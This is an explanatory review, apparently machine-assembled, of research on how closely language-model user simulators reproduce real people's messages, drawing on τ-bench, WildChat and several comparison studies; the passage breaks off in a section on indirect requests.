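# How faithfully language models predict what real people say given their intentions

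## What does it mean to predict what someone will say from what they want?

In user simulation, a computer program plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Today the program is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A developer tells the model what a person wants, such as to return a pair of shoes or get a cover letter written, and the model writes the messages that person might send. Developers use these simulated conversations to test assistants cheaply and repeatably, and to produce training data where real conversations are scarce or private, as *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) sets out. A language model can also help with the reverse task, estimating what a person wants from what they said. Both practices depend on how closely the model's predictions match what people really say.

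### Sampling and scoring

Underneath both practices lies a conditional probability. Write g for the speaker's intent, meaning whatever the speaker wants to achieve in the conversation. Write p for the person, c for the context (mainly the conversation so far) and u for the utterance. A speaker model is any model that gives

P(u | g, p, c),

the probability that this person, with this intent, at this point, says u. Researchers often shorten this to P(u | g), which hides something. Dropping p turns the formula into an average over whoever tends to have that intent:

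P(u | g, c) = Σₚ P(p | g, c) · P(u | g, p, c)

A model can match how people talk on average and still be wrong about each person, for instance by making teenagers too wordy and lawyers too curt.

The more familiar use of a speaker model is sampling. The model draws one utterance according to its probabilities, the assistant replies, the exchange joins the context, and the model draws the next utterance. A speaker model running in this loop is a user simulator. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, write the probability of a whole conversation as a product over turns:

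P(conversation) = Πₜ P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here h is the history, a is the assistant's reply, and π is the assistant's rule for choosing replies. The simulator supplies only the user factors. But each message it produces becomes part of the history for every later message, so a small oddity in turn one, such as too much detail, changes what the assistant does next and what is left for the user to say in turn three.

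Scoring takes something a real person has already said and, without simulating a conversation, uses the speaker model to compute its probability under each of several candidate intents. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for a grocery-shopping task and a simulated home robot. The system prompts a language model with "Role-play as a person who wants g" for each candidate goal g, and records the probability the model gives to the person's words. For example, "I'd like something sweet" should be more probable for a shopper who wants cocoa than for one who wants noodles. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into probabilities for the intents. One extra candidate is a person with no stated goal. If the words are most probable under that candidate, the right intent is probably missing from the list, and the system looks for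 new ones to add.

### Why there is no correct sentence

Suppose a hundred people want to move a dentist's appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, and each opens a chat with the clinic's assistant. Their first messages fall into four kinds. The last column gives the first messages from a simulator run a hundred times with the same intent. The simulator and all the numbers are invented.

| First message | Real people | Simulator |
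|---|---|---|
| "can I change my appointment" | 40 | 4 |
| "need to move tues to thurs" | 30 | 5 |
| "Hello, I'd like to move my Tuesday 3 pm appointment to Thursday afternoon, please." | 20 | 90 |
| "I can't make Tuesday" | 10 | 1 |

Every line from the simulator is one that a real person wrote, so a judge who read its messages one at a time would find nothing wrong with them. But half of the real people never mentioned the new day, compared with only five of the simulated ones. An assistant that never asks "which day?" would therefore pass the clinic's simulated test and then fail with patients.

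A standard measure of this kind of mismatch is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns. Here it is (36 + 25 + 70 + 9) / 2, or 70 points out of a possible 100. A simulator that always produced the most common real message wouldn't do much better, because it would still be 60 points off. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) use this measure for several comparisons in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, and they object to judging simulated dialogues one by one because that can miss such patterns. Tennenholtz and colleagues state the same requirement formally. The simulator must match the true conditional distribution of user behaviour, and must still match it when the assistant changes.

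The same model can also be used in reverse, to infer what someone wants from what they say. When someone writes "I can't make Tuesday", the clinic's software has to work out whether they want a new day or want to cancel. Suppose both intents are equally common, and that 30 in every 100 people who want to cancel use those words, compared with 10 in every 100 who want a new day. Then one in four people who write the sentence wants a new day. Replacing the 10 with the simulator's figure of 1 lowers that estimate to 1 in 31, about 3%. An error on a rare wording barely affects the results of a simulated test, but it can badly distort an inference about someone who uses that wording.

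### From agendas to language models

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) traces simulated users back to statistical models of the 1990s. Training an early spoken information system took around ten thousand dialogues, but nobody could record dialogues with a system that did not exist yet. In 2007, *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, offered what became the best-known rule-based solution. Their simulated user has a goal made up of constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the centre of town) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The program turns each item into a pending move and stacks the moves in an agenda, with "bye" at the bottom. At each turn it takes one or more moves off the top. If the system mishears and offers a wine bar, the program puts a correction on top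 of the stack, so it comes out first. After training on tens of thousands of these simulated dialogues, the system found a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues with 40 human subjects. The simulator worked with moves such as inform(drinks = beer), so whether it worded things as people do hardly came up. Writing such rules by hand for each new domain is slow, as *MUSE* (2026) points out, and later researchers learned the user's behaviour from recorded dialogues instead. Language models then removed most of the remaining labour, and they produce actual sentences.

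There are two main ways to get a speaker model out of a language model. The easier one is the prompted simulator, a general assistant model instructed in its prompt to play a user with a given intent. This needs no training data, and the developer can add a persona prompt, which describes the person to be played. But the model's makers trained it to write complete, tidy, helpful answers, and people who want help seldom write like that, so the simulator may not sound like real users. The developer can ask for typos and short messages, as *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) did for the prompted simulators in its comparison.

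The alternative is a user model trained on real people's messages. Chat models normally learn to produce the assistant's turns, but Naous and colleagues trained theirs to produce the user's turns and to signal when the user would leave. The worry here is the opposite, that a model that has learned to talk like the people in the logs may stray from its assigned task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes existing simulators as subject to this trade-off and presents a training method that aims to avoid it. Either kind of model can score utterances as well as sample them, provided that whoever runs it can access the probabilities it assigns to text.

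### A customer-service test and a million chat logs

Two settings supply much of the evidence on how well all this works, and they ask rather different things of a simulator.

τ-bench, released in 2024, is a test for customer-service agents, that is, assistants that can act on a company's records as well as talk. Each task starts from a written instruction for the customer. In one airline task the customer wants to change their latest booking so that it goes to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day; if the airline won't allow the change, they want to cancel and rebook. The instruction also says to be concise. A prompted simulator receives this text and plays the customer. The agent receives the airline's policy (no changes to basic economy tickets, for example) and a set of tools for looking up and altering reservations. The two exchange messages until the customer is done.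 Then a program compares the final state of the database with the state it should be in, and the agent passes or fails.

The original release has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and its maintainers now mark it as outdated, according to the wiki article *Τ bench* on systems-analysis.ru. It has had two successors. In one, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the simulated customer can also take actions, such as restarting a phone, while the agent gives directions. But the most thorough comparisons of simulated and human customers still use the original release.

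τ-bench mainly needs its simulated customer to convey everything in the instruction in time, without additions or contradictions. If the customer forgets to mention the fallback plan, the database ends up wrong and the agent is marked as failing. *τ²-Bench* had annotators check simulated user turns by hand, and they found far fewer errors in the new telecom tasks, where the phone's actual state limits what the customer can sensibly do. The annotators also checked that each turn continued the conversation naturally. However, the pass-or-fail score depends only on the database, so a simulator could get every task right by that measure while writing nothing like a real customer.

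The other setting, WildChat, is a collection of real chatbot conversations rather than a test. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4. Anyone could use them without an account if they agreed to the collection and release of their chats. This yielded about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. About 41% of the conversations have more than one turn. English makes up 53% of the turns, followed by Chinese and Russian. In a sample of English conversations, 62% opened with a request for help with writing, mostly creative. The release includes the time of each conversation, the user's country and state, some browser data and a scrambled version of the internet address, but it has no field for what the person wanted.

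The main attraction of this data is that it comes from real people pursuing their own ends. But these people sought free access to ChatGPT and did not mind publication, so they are presumably not representative of any wider group. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and needs more care. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in traffic late in the period, much of it not ordinary conversation, and uses only the data from before September 2024. It also treats results about individual users with caution, because a scrambled address does not reliably identify a person. How much of the corpus remains after filtering depends on the purpose. Gul and colleagues, who wanted multi-turn conversations for training, kept 199,249 out of roughly 3.2 million.

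### Where the intent comes from

To check a speaker model, researchers need to know what a person said and what that person wanted. Records of what people said are easy to find, but it is hard to learn what they wanted. Researchers have two ways to do this, and neither is really satisfactory.

One way to know a person's intent, g, is to assign it. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people online, gave them τ-bench's customer instructions and had them talk to the same agent that the simulators talk to. The instructions state g, and the people and the simulators get the same ones, so the comparison is very well controlled. But the participants were paid to play customers. None of them had a flight to change, and they lost nothing if the agent refused the request.

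There is some fairly old evidence that this matters. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) studied a Pittsburgh telephone line that gave out bus times and took the transit authority's real calls at night and on weekends. They assigned three trips each to 39 recruits, who called the line to ask about them, and compared 102 of these dialogues with 200 from the public. The recruits used more words per turn and took more turns. They completed 80.7% of their tasks, against 67% for real callers. Real callers interrupted more and asked for help more often. Most of them opened with a bus route number, while recruits often opened with a place. The overall mix of moves in the conversations was similar, however.

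It would be too quick to put all of this down to acting. Many real callers already knew their route and only wanted its timetable, whereas the recruits had to find out how to get from one place to another. So the two groups differed in what they wanted as well as in how they said it. Some real callers were also standing in the street: 20% of their utterances contained nothing but background noise, against 2% for the recruits. What the comparison does establish is that assigning intents can give a misleading picture of users in at least two ways, by changing how people talk and by handing them wants that few people have. (The 40 subjects who tried out Schatzmann and colleagues' system were working from assigned tasks too.)

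More studies should present tasks as Ai and colleagues did in the bus study, where recruits saw maps and pictures instead of written tasks that might suggest wording to them. People who play τ-bench customers read a written instruction and can borrow its phrases, just as a language model can. If they do, the human baseline will resemble the simulators more than real customers would.

The other way is to start with people pursuing their own aims, so that no human has to act, and reconstruct the intent afterwards. For their training data, Naous and colleagues gave each complete WildChat conversation to GPT-4o, which wrote a general summary of what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues likewise reduced each of about 1,000 real dialogues to a scenario such as "create a resume for an accounts assistant position", then had simulators act it out. This approach is partly circular, because the reconstructed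 intent is a function of the whole conversation, ĝ = f(u₁, a₁, …, u_T), and so already contains some information about the utterances u₁, u₂ and so on that the speaker model has to predict from it.

One consequence is that a summary of what someone wanted can include things they thought of only partway through the chat. Suppose someone asks for a poem about their mother's garden, reads it, and only then thinks of having it in French. In a summary of the whole chat, the user wanted a French poem about a garden. A simulator given that summary will very likely ask for French in its first message, which the real person didn't do because they hadn't thought of it yet. The simulator then looks too forthcoming, partly because of the summary.

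Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general version of this point: a label that someone draws from a finished conversation depends partly on what the assistant did in it. Their example is a traveller labelled "frustrated" in logs where the airline's agent was no good. Give that label to a simulator, pair it with a flawless new agent, and the simulated traveller gets angry anyway. In their experiments on WildChat, simulators that had trained on summaries of whole conversations ran to 7.37 turns on average, against 4.31 for real users. Their simplest remedy is to use only facts that are fixed before the conversation starts. (Another is to label the user's state turn by turn, from the conversation up to that point.)

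The simple remedy is right in principle, but chat logs contain almost nothing from before the first message. Even the "cognitive profile" in those experiments, which represents a trait the user brings to the conversation, came from a language model that had read the full conversation. Researchers who have only the logs have to reconstruct what the user wanted, though they can do so with more or less care.

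Reconstruction also misses wants that people leave unstated. Someone might type "write a letter to my landlord", want a formal tone, get one, and leave. The formal tone was part of the intent but appears nowhere in the user's messages. Reconstructed intents therefore overrepresent stated wants, which makes them harder to use for studying underspecification, the habit of leaving out details that the listener needs.

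### How much the stated intent gives away

An accurate intent can still be too detailed or too vague, and its level of detail changes what the simulator has to do. With no intent at all, a simulator playing the dentist's patient might open by asking for a recipe, and there is nothing to compare its messages with. With "wants to change an appointment", it has a general goal but must choose the wording and details. With "wants to move the Tuesday 3 pm appointment to Thursday afternoon", the easiest way to produce an accurate message is to restate the instruction in the first person.

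Naous and colleagues ran into both extremes in early trials. Without an intent, they could not steer the simulator to a task, and with a fully detailed one, the simulator copied from it. They settled on summaries that state the overall goal and leave out the specifics. They measured prediction by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model faces at each word or piece of a word, so lower is better. On PRISM, a separate set of real conversations, even such a summary roughly halved their larger model's perplexity on the users' messages, from 14.92 to 7.42. Some of that drop is expected, because knowing what people want should help predict what they say. Some of it may come from topic words that the summary took from the messages, which would make those words easier to predict. We can't tell from the perplexities how much each contributed. A more detailed summary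 would presumably lower perplexity further, and a copy of the conversation would bring it almost to 1, so two perplexities are comparable only if the intents behind them are about equally detailed.

Gul and colleagues address the copying problem by using two versions of each intent. The simulator receives an abstract version. A separate model, acting as judge, receives a detailed version divided into sub-goals and counts how many of them the simulator's messages cover. A simulator that only paraphrases the abstract version therefore scores low. This seems sensible, but the simulator can match a detail only by luck if the abstract version doesn't imply it at all.

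τ-bench sits near the detailed end of this scale. Its instructions spell out the booking, the change and the fallback, and what remains for the simulator is mostly wording and timing: which fact to give now and which to hold back until the agent asks. A simulator working from a WildChat summary has to invent particulars as well, such as which job the resume is for and what the applicant did before. Doing well at one of these is weak evidence of doing well at the other.

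## How close do simulated speakers come to real ones on the same task?

In the τ-bench comparison by Zhou and colleagues, 451 paid participants living in the United States played the customers. They formed three separate groups, each covering all 165 tasks, so every task has three human conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. Eighteen were commercial, nine had open weights, and researchers had trained the other four to imitate users or to sound human. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

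Three conversations are too few to show how customers with one particular instruction tend to talk, unlike the invented dentist's hundred patients with the same wish. Zhou and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks and compared how often people and a simulator do something across all of them. But a simulator could score well on this measure even if it is chattier than people in some tasks and curter in others, because the differences can cancel out.

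### Four kinds of behaviour and one index

A program counts four kinds of behaviour in the customer's messages, mostly by matching words and patterns:

- Communication style covers the length of messages, the share with three words or fewer, polite words such as "please" and "sorry", dashes, bare acknowledgements such as "ok", repeated phrases, how much message length varies within a conversation, and slips in which the customer talks like the agent.
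- Information pattern covers the length of the opening message and of messages generally, the number of order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message, and the share of the customer's words that come in the first two messages.
- Clarification covers signs of uncertainty ("I think") and certainty ("definitely"), along with questions that push back, ask what the agent means or ask for information.
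- Error reaction covers signs of frustration, accusations ("useless") and changes of plan ("on second thought").

Each count gets a Dice score, which compares the simulator's figure M with the human figure H:

Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite word, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. The Dice score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 6.7. The score for each kind of behaviour is the mean of its Dice scores.

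The formula depends only on the ratio of M to H, so a simulator that does something three times as often as people scores 50, whether the behaviour is common or very rare. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, people asked the agent to clarify something in 0.8% of their turns and GPT-5-mini never did, which scores zero even though the difference is small.

The User-Sim Index averages the four behaviour scores with two others. One comes from the outcome calibration error. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, take the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The other comes from a survey. After each conversation the participants rated the agent, the models rated the same conversations, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between their ratings on a scale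 from 0 to 1. Writing D1 to D4 for the behaviour scores and ECE for the outcome calibration error,

Index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)] / 6

### The largest gap is in style

The best simulator, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. This human–human ceiling is the best score a simulator can be expected to reach.

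| Component | People against people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Best simulator on this component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 (GPT-5-mini) |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 (GPT-5.1) |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 (Claude 3 Haiku) |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
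| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

Only two of the 31 simulators scored above 50 on communication style. The others wrote too politely and almost never in fragments. A separate formality classifier labelled 70% of a default simulator's turns as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

In one airline transcript, the agent pulled up the wrong booking and the human customer just repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, in the same role, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to go ahead and add bags to the wrong one. In a retail task, a person who wanted the same luggage in red asked, "Is that even possible?" and then gave a name and postcode. GPT-4o's customer hoped for better luck with each email address it tried and wondered whether it was "cursed with bad luck today". Across all its turns, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did,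 14.6% against 7.3%.

Some of the style gap is trivial, though. In the 50-task test, 59% of GPT-5-mini's turns contained a long dash, compared with 1.7% of people's, which gives a Dice score of about 6. Dashes are one of eight style counts, so a program that removed most of them could add nearly 12 points to the style score and 2 to the index, but the change would hardly affect an agent. The shortage of very short messages matters more, because an agent has to work out what a fragment means.

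Zhou and colleagues point out that the error-reaction score counts frustration and changes of plan in every turn, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. A high score therefore doesn't show that simulators react to an agent's mistakes as people do. For example, the program treats the word "instead" as a sign of a changed plan, so the luggage customer's first message, which asks for the set "in red instead", would apparently count as a reaction to an error.

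### What happens to the agent's success rate

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with human customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. A company that relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would expect its agent to fail in about 22% of conversations, but the agent failed in about 36% of those with people.

Zhou and colleagues describe such simulators as an "easy mode" because they volunteer what the agent needs, go along with its mistakes and rarely lose patience. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary these habits one at a time to test their effect on the success rate. However, all four specially trained models gave the agent a lower success rate than people did, and UserLM, the user model that Naous and colleagues trained, scored only 62.0 on the index. Zhou and colleagues attribute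 this to poor instruction-following. A simulated customer who forgets the booking number makes the agent's job harder without being realistic.

The human figure of 63.6% also has problems. It may be too low, because a paid participant can overlook the fallback plan in a written instruction, whereas someone with a real booking is less likely to forget what they want. But the recruits on the Pittsburgh bus line completed more of their tasks than real callers did, which suggests the opposite bias. GPT-5 also screened the human conversations, and the comparison kept only those that passed. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. If it tended to reject curt or careless people, the remaining sample is more diligent than the original.

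Simulators seem to match people much better on outcome calibration than on style. Success rates differ somewhat even between two groups of people, and the human–human error was 0.081. All but three of the simulators had errors between 0.081 and 0.19. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human–human error, although its style score was 26.4 and its index 60.3. So a simulator can sound very little like people and still give about the right success rate at each level of difficulty. It may still fail on different tasks than people do, because opposite errors within a difficulty group cancel out.

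These success rates also depend on τ-bench's check of the final database, and the participants often disagreed with it. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and had failed or only partially succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Participants could have been wrong about what the agent had done, but later audits also found faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring. Even if a simulator reproduces the official success rate, a developer may learn little from it about whether customers would be satisfied.

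### Easily pleased

Developers also can't rely on the simulator's satisfaction ratings to match those of real users. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 closely because its ratings were about typical. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 steps higher than people did on a three-step scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 steps higher on a five-step scale. It rated task success slightly lower than the participants did. The model overrated how pleasant the experience seemed, having only read about what the participants had been through.

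A larger set of conversations shows the same tendency more strongly. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had 146 people hold 2,124 conversations with AI assistants about planning trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a skill. Simulators built on GPT models, each given one of 85 invented profiles, held another 1,856 under similar instructions. The human participants were assigned tasks but followed their own tastes, and they could swap a task that didn't fit their lives. Their situation was therefore somewhere between that of paid customers reading from a brief and that of people with their own plans.

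| In the conversations of | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (words or pieces of words) per user message | 37 | 178 |
| User gives only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| User gives no feedback | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| User promises to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Tone is polite, as opposed to neutral or rude | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Language is formal | 49.8% | 77.9% |

The human participants mostly took the assistant's answer and moved on, while the simulators thanked it and promised to carry out its plan. Although the 85 profiles covered different ages, jobs and personalities, all but a handful of the simulated conversations were polite and approving.

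The real and simulated speakers also differed in their tasks and assistants. The people worked from 79 task descriptions and the simulators from 22. The people talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulators talked only to GPT models. Wang and colleagues checked whether the choice of assistant could explain the results, and found that people gave no feedback in 76.5% of their conversations with GPT assistants and 68.6% of those with other assistants. That difference is far too small to explain the gap in the table. The simulators' instructions are harder to rule out as a cause. All the simulators used one company's models and one set of prompts, and a different prompt might have produced less gratitude.

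The politeness figures measure something different from the 49.0% that Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-4o, though they look far more extreme. Zhou and colleagues counted a τ-bench turn as polite if it contained a word from a list. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the tone of each whole conversation, which one warm closing message might decide. Simulators scored well above people in both comparisons, but we can't use the figures to say which simulators were more polite.

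The simulators' average ratings of their own conversations for detail, practicality and variety were above 1.9 out of 2, while people's average ratings of theirs ranged from 1.57 to 1.66. The simulators' satisfaction was most clearly misplaced in meal planning, where they rated the variety of options 1.59 and outside annotators who read the same conversations rated it 0.65. Typically, the assistant had offered very few options and the simulator had accepted them.

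Wang and colleagues also found some similarities between real and simulated speakers. People settled the broad plan before the details in 94.5% of conversations and simulators did so in 84.1%, although simulators choosing gifts often skipped the details. The assistant's suggestions were about equally useful to both groups, but this is weak evidence of similarity because the automatic judge rated usefulness as high in more than 98% of each group's conversations, which left little room to detect a difference.

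### People with their own aims

None of these participants started out wanting what they asked for, but the users in realsim, a framework built by Liu and colleagues, presumably did. Realsim uses about 1,000 real English dialogues from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-1M. In each dialogue, the user spent at least four turns on a single task. The tasks come from 16 areas, including cybersecurity, nutrition, job applications and poetry.

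Seven simulators then played the user in the same scenarios, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant: UserLM and two versions each of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemma 3. These three general models played the user once as "a human user" and once with an informed persona, a short description of a suitable person. The comparison covers eight dimensions: the kind of help the user asks for, feedback to the assistant, emotion, personal information, apparent knowledge of the subject, length, readability and vocabulary, and errors.

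| Speaker | Words per conversation | Error rate | Distance from real users: feedback | Distance from real users: personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.17 | – | – |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 2.00 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 412 | 1.98 | 25.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 2.06 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 524 | 2.95 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 9.91 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
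| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 6.52 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.77 | 6.7 | 22.7 |

Real users wrote 150 words per conversation, while the prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. Real users and GPT-5.2 with an informed persona both averaged seven turns, but real users wrote about 21 words per turn and GPT-5.2 wrote about 300. A person typing 40 words a minute would need more than fifty minutes to write GPT-5.2's seven turns.

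The extra words included many invented personal details. Prompted simulators mentioned relatives, colleagues, past events and future plans much more than real users did, and the informed persona widened the gap for all three models. The simulators also praised the assistant and expressed joy more often. They asked for different kinds of help, too. In job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or revise something, while GPT-4o-mini's simulated users asked how to improve a resume. A developer testing on those simulated users would learn much more about how well the chatbot gives advice than about how well it writes resumes.

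Gemma 3 and GPT-4o-mini made far fewer errors than real users, according to a grammar checker. GPT-5.2 with the generic persona had an average error rate only 0.74 above the real one, because some of its conversations had too many errors and others too few. Liu and colleagues also compared the full distributions, and found that GPT-5.2's error rates would have to shift by 4.02 on average to match the real ones. The Dice scores for τ-bench would miss this difference, because they compare only averages.

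Real users write more about some subjects than others, and prompted simulators also largely failed to reproduce this pattern. Across the 16 subject areas, the correlation between real and simulated lengths ranged from −0.02 to 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

UserLM came closest on most dimensions, but the comparison in the table favored it. It was trained on WildChat, the source of many of the test dialogues. Liu and colleagues also followed its developers' advice and rejected any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which limited how wordy it could be.

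For the prompted simulators, the comparison has the problems with reconstructed scenarios described in the previous section, and the assistants also differed. The WildChat users were talking to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, whereas every simulated user was talking to GPT-4o-mini. If the earlier chatbots made more mistakes, real users had more to complain about, and the assistants explain some of the difference in praise. They seem unlikely to explain the difference in length, which also appears in τ-bench and in the planning conversations. In both, people received their tasks from researchers, so the difference in length doesn't depend on one way of obtaining the intent.

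### Predicting one person's next message

These comparisons all concern groups, but a speaker model should also be able to tell people apart. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to that in *Real or Robotic?*. They gave nine open models a WildChat user's first message and the chatbot's reply, and asked each model to write the user's next message or indicate that the user would leave. Each model did this for 2,000 English conversations with each of 46 prompts, which produced 828,000 attempts in total.

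Ivey and colleagues computed 21 properties of each message, such as its length, sentiment, grammar and topic, and correlated the simulated values with the real ones. A high correlation for length means that the simulator tends to write longer messages where real people did. A simulator whose messages were always five times as long as the real ones would still have a perfect correlation. The Dice score would penalize the excess length, but not a failure to reproduce which people wrote longer messages.

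The correlations were low, but twelve people who had not written any of the conversations tried the same task and did no better than the models on vocabulary, meaning or style. So on most measures, the low scores partly reflect how hard it is to guess a stranger's next message from one exchange. The people did better than the models on grammar and on predicting when the user would leave. The models kept the conversation going between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time and predicted departures worse than a coin toss. The models also weren't given a statement of the user's intent, so the task tested guessing what someone wants as much as putting it into words.

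In a follow-up on 100,000 conversations, simulators came closer to people whose first message was long, polite and free of typos than to people who were rude or made mistakes. Simulated messages varied relatively little between conversations, so they mainly resembled people who already wrote somewhat like a language model. Simulators were also better at continuing a story than a conversation about programming. They did roughly as well in Chinese and Russian as in English.

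### Is assistant training to blame?

The usual explanation for these results is that prompted simulators carry habits from their assistant training into the role of the user. Wang and colleagues explain simulated users' promises to follow advice this way, saying that they behave as if they were there to take the assistant's orders. The preference for polite, careful writers in the WildChat test also fits this explanation.

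Better instructions did not remove these habits, which suggests that a bland default prompt is not their only cause. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, still well above the human 11%. Uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for humans, and turns with dashes rose to 73%. Frustration fell, despite the instruction to show more. The outcome calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

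About four of those six lost points come from the error-reaction score, which depends on rare words. The share of emotional turns fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, which is probably a few messages in 50 conversations. So this is weak evidence that instructions make a simulator worse overall, but better evidence that they don't change each habit by the intended amount. Ivey and colleagues found large differences between prompts, larger than those between models, but their worst prompt was one of several written to override the models' polite, long-winded manner.

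A direct test of the effect of assistant training would have the same model play the same customers before and after that training. None of these four studies makes that comparison. Published models differ in size, data and training methods all at once, so comparing them can't isolate that effect.

The explanation doesn't predict some features of simulated speech very well. A habit of tidy writing doesn't lead us to expect GPT-5.2's errors, and a helpful manner doesn't obviously produce GPT-4o's unlucky luggage customer. That customer may be the result of overacting, since τ-bench instructions can specify a personality, which a model may exaggerate and a paid participant may largely ignore. Some of the wordiness could have a simpler cause, which is that typing takes effort for a person but not for a simulator. Training on assistant answers probably makes the wordiness worse, but a model without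 that training would still have no reason to save keystrokes unless it had learned to from people who do.

Newer and more capable models don't reliably do better. Zhou and colleagues plotted the index against ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and found a reliable rise only among OpenAI's GPT models, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, slightly less than the small, older Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 61.8. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the original agent, the ranking of five simulators stayed nearly the same, although no people talked to that agent.

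Every simulator in these studies is now an old model. The WildChat prediction test used open models from 2024, and the most recent simulators in the other comparisons are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In realsim, GPT-5.2 was closer than GPT-4o-mini to real users in the kinds of help it asked for, its feedback and its emotions, but further from them in length. So a developer who switches to a newer simulator can't assume that the old errors have shrunk or that they are still in the same direction.

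## Are real people less direct than simulated ones?

Prompted simulators write longer and more polite messages than people do, and they leave the assistant with less to work out. Whether real people are therefore less direct depends on what "less direct" means. It can refer to three habits, and most of the evidence concerns only two of them.

Suppose someone wants an assistant to book a quiet restaurant for four people at seven on Friday. They could ask for exactly that in one sentence, or they could write one of these:

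| Habit | What the person writes |
|---|---|
| Indirectness | "We still have nowhere to eat on Friday." |
| Underspecification | "Book a restaurant for Friday." |
| Gradual disclosure | "Book a restaurant for Friday at seven." Then, "There are four of us." Then, "Somewhere quiet." |

In the indirect version, the assistant has to work out that the person is asking for something. The underspecified message is clearly a request, but it leaves out the time, the number of people and the wish for quiet. With gradual disclosure, the assistant eventually gets every detail. Each habit can occur without the others. For example, "The four of us were hoping to eat somewhere quiet at seven on Friday" is indirect but includes every detail.

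Linguists use "indirect" only for the form of a request. The philosopher John Searle described an indirect speech act as doing one thing by way of another. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but it works as a request. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, a request intrudes on the listener's freedom, and an indirect form softens the intrusion. In 1984 Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Elite Olshtain divided requests into three levels of directness: direct ("Close the window"), conventionally indirect ("Could you close the window?") and hints ("It's cold in here"). Listeners recognise "could you" as a request out of habit, but they need the situation to interpret a hint. A simulator could therefore use "could you" more often than people do and still hint less often.

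### How much people reveal at the start

Gul and colleagues measured how gradually users disclosed their goals in their 2,000 test conversations from WildChat. Each conversation had a list of sub-goals, and GPT-5.6-Luna marked which ones each user message expressed. Simulators then got only a general summary of what each user wanted and played that user, and GPT-5.6-Luna marked their messages the same way.

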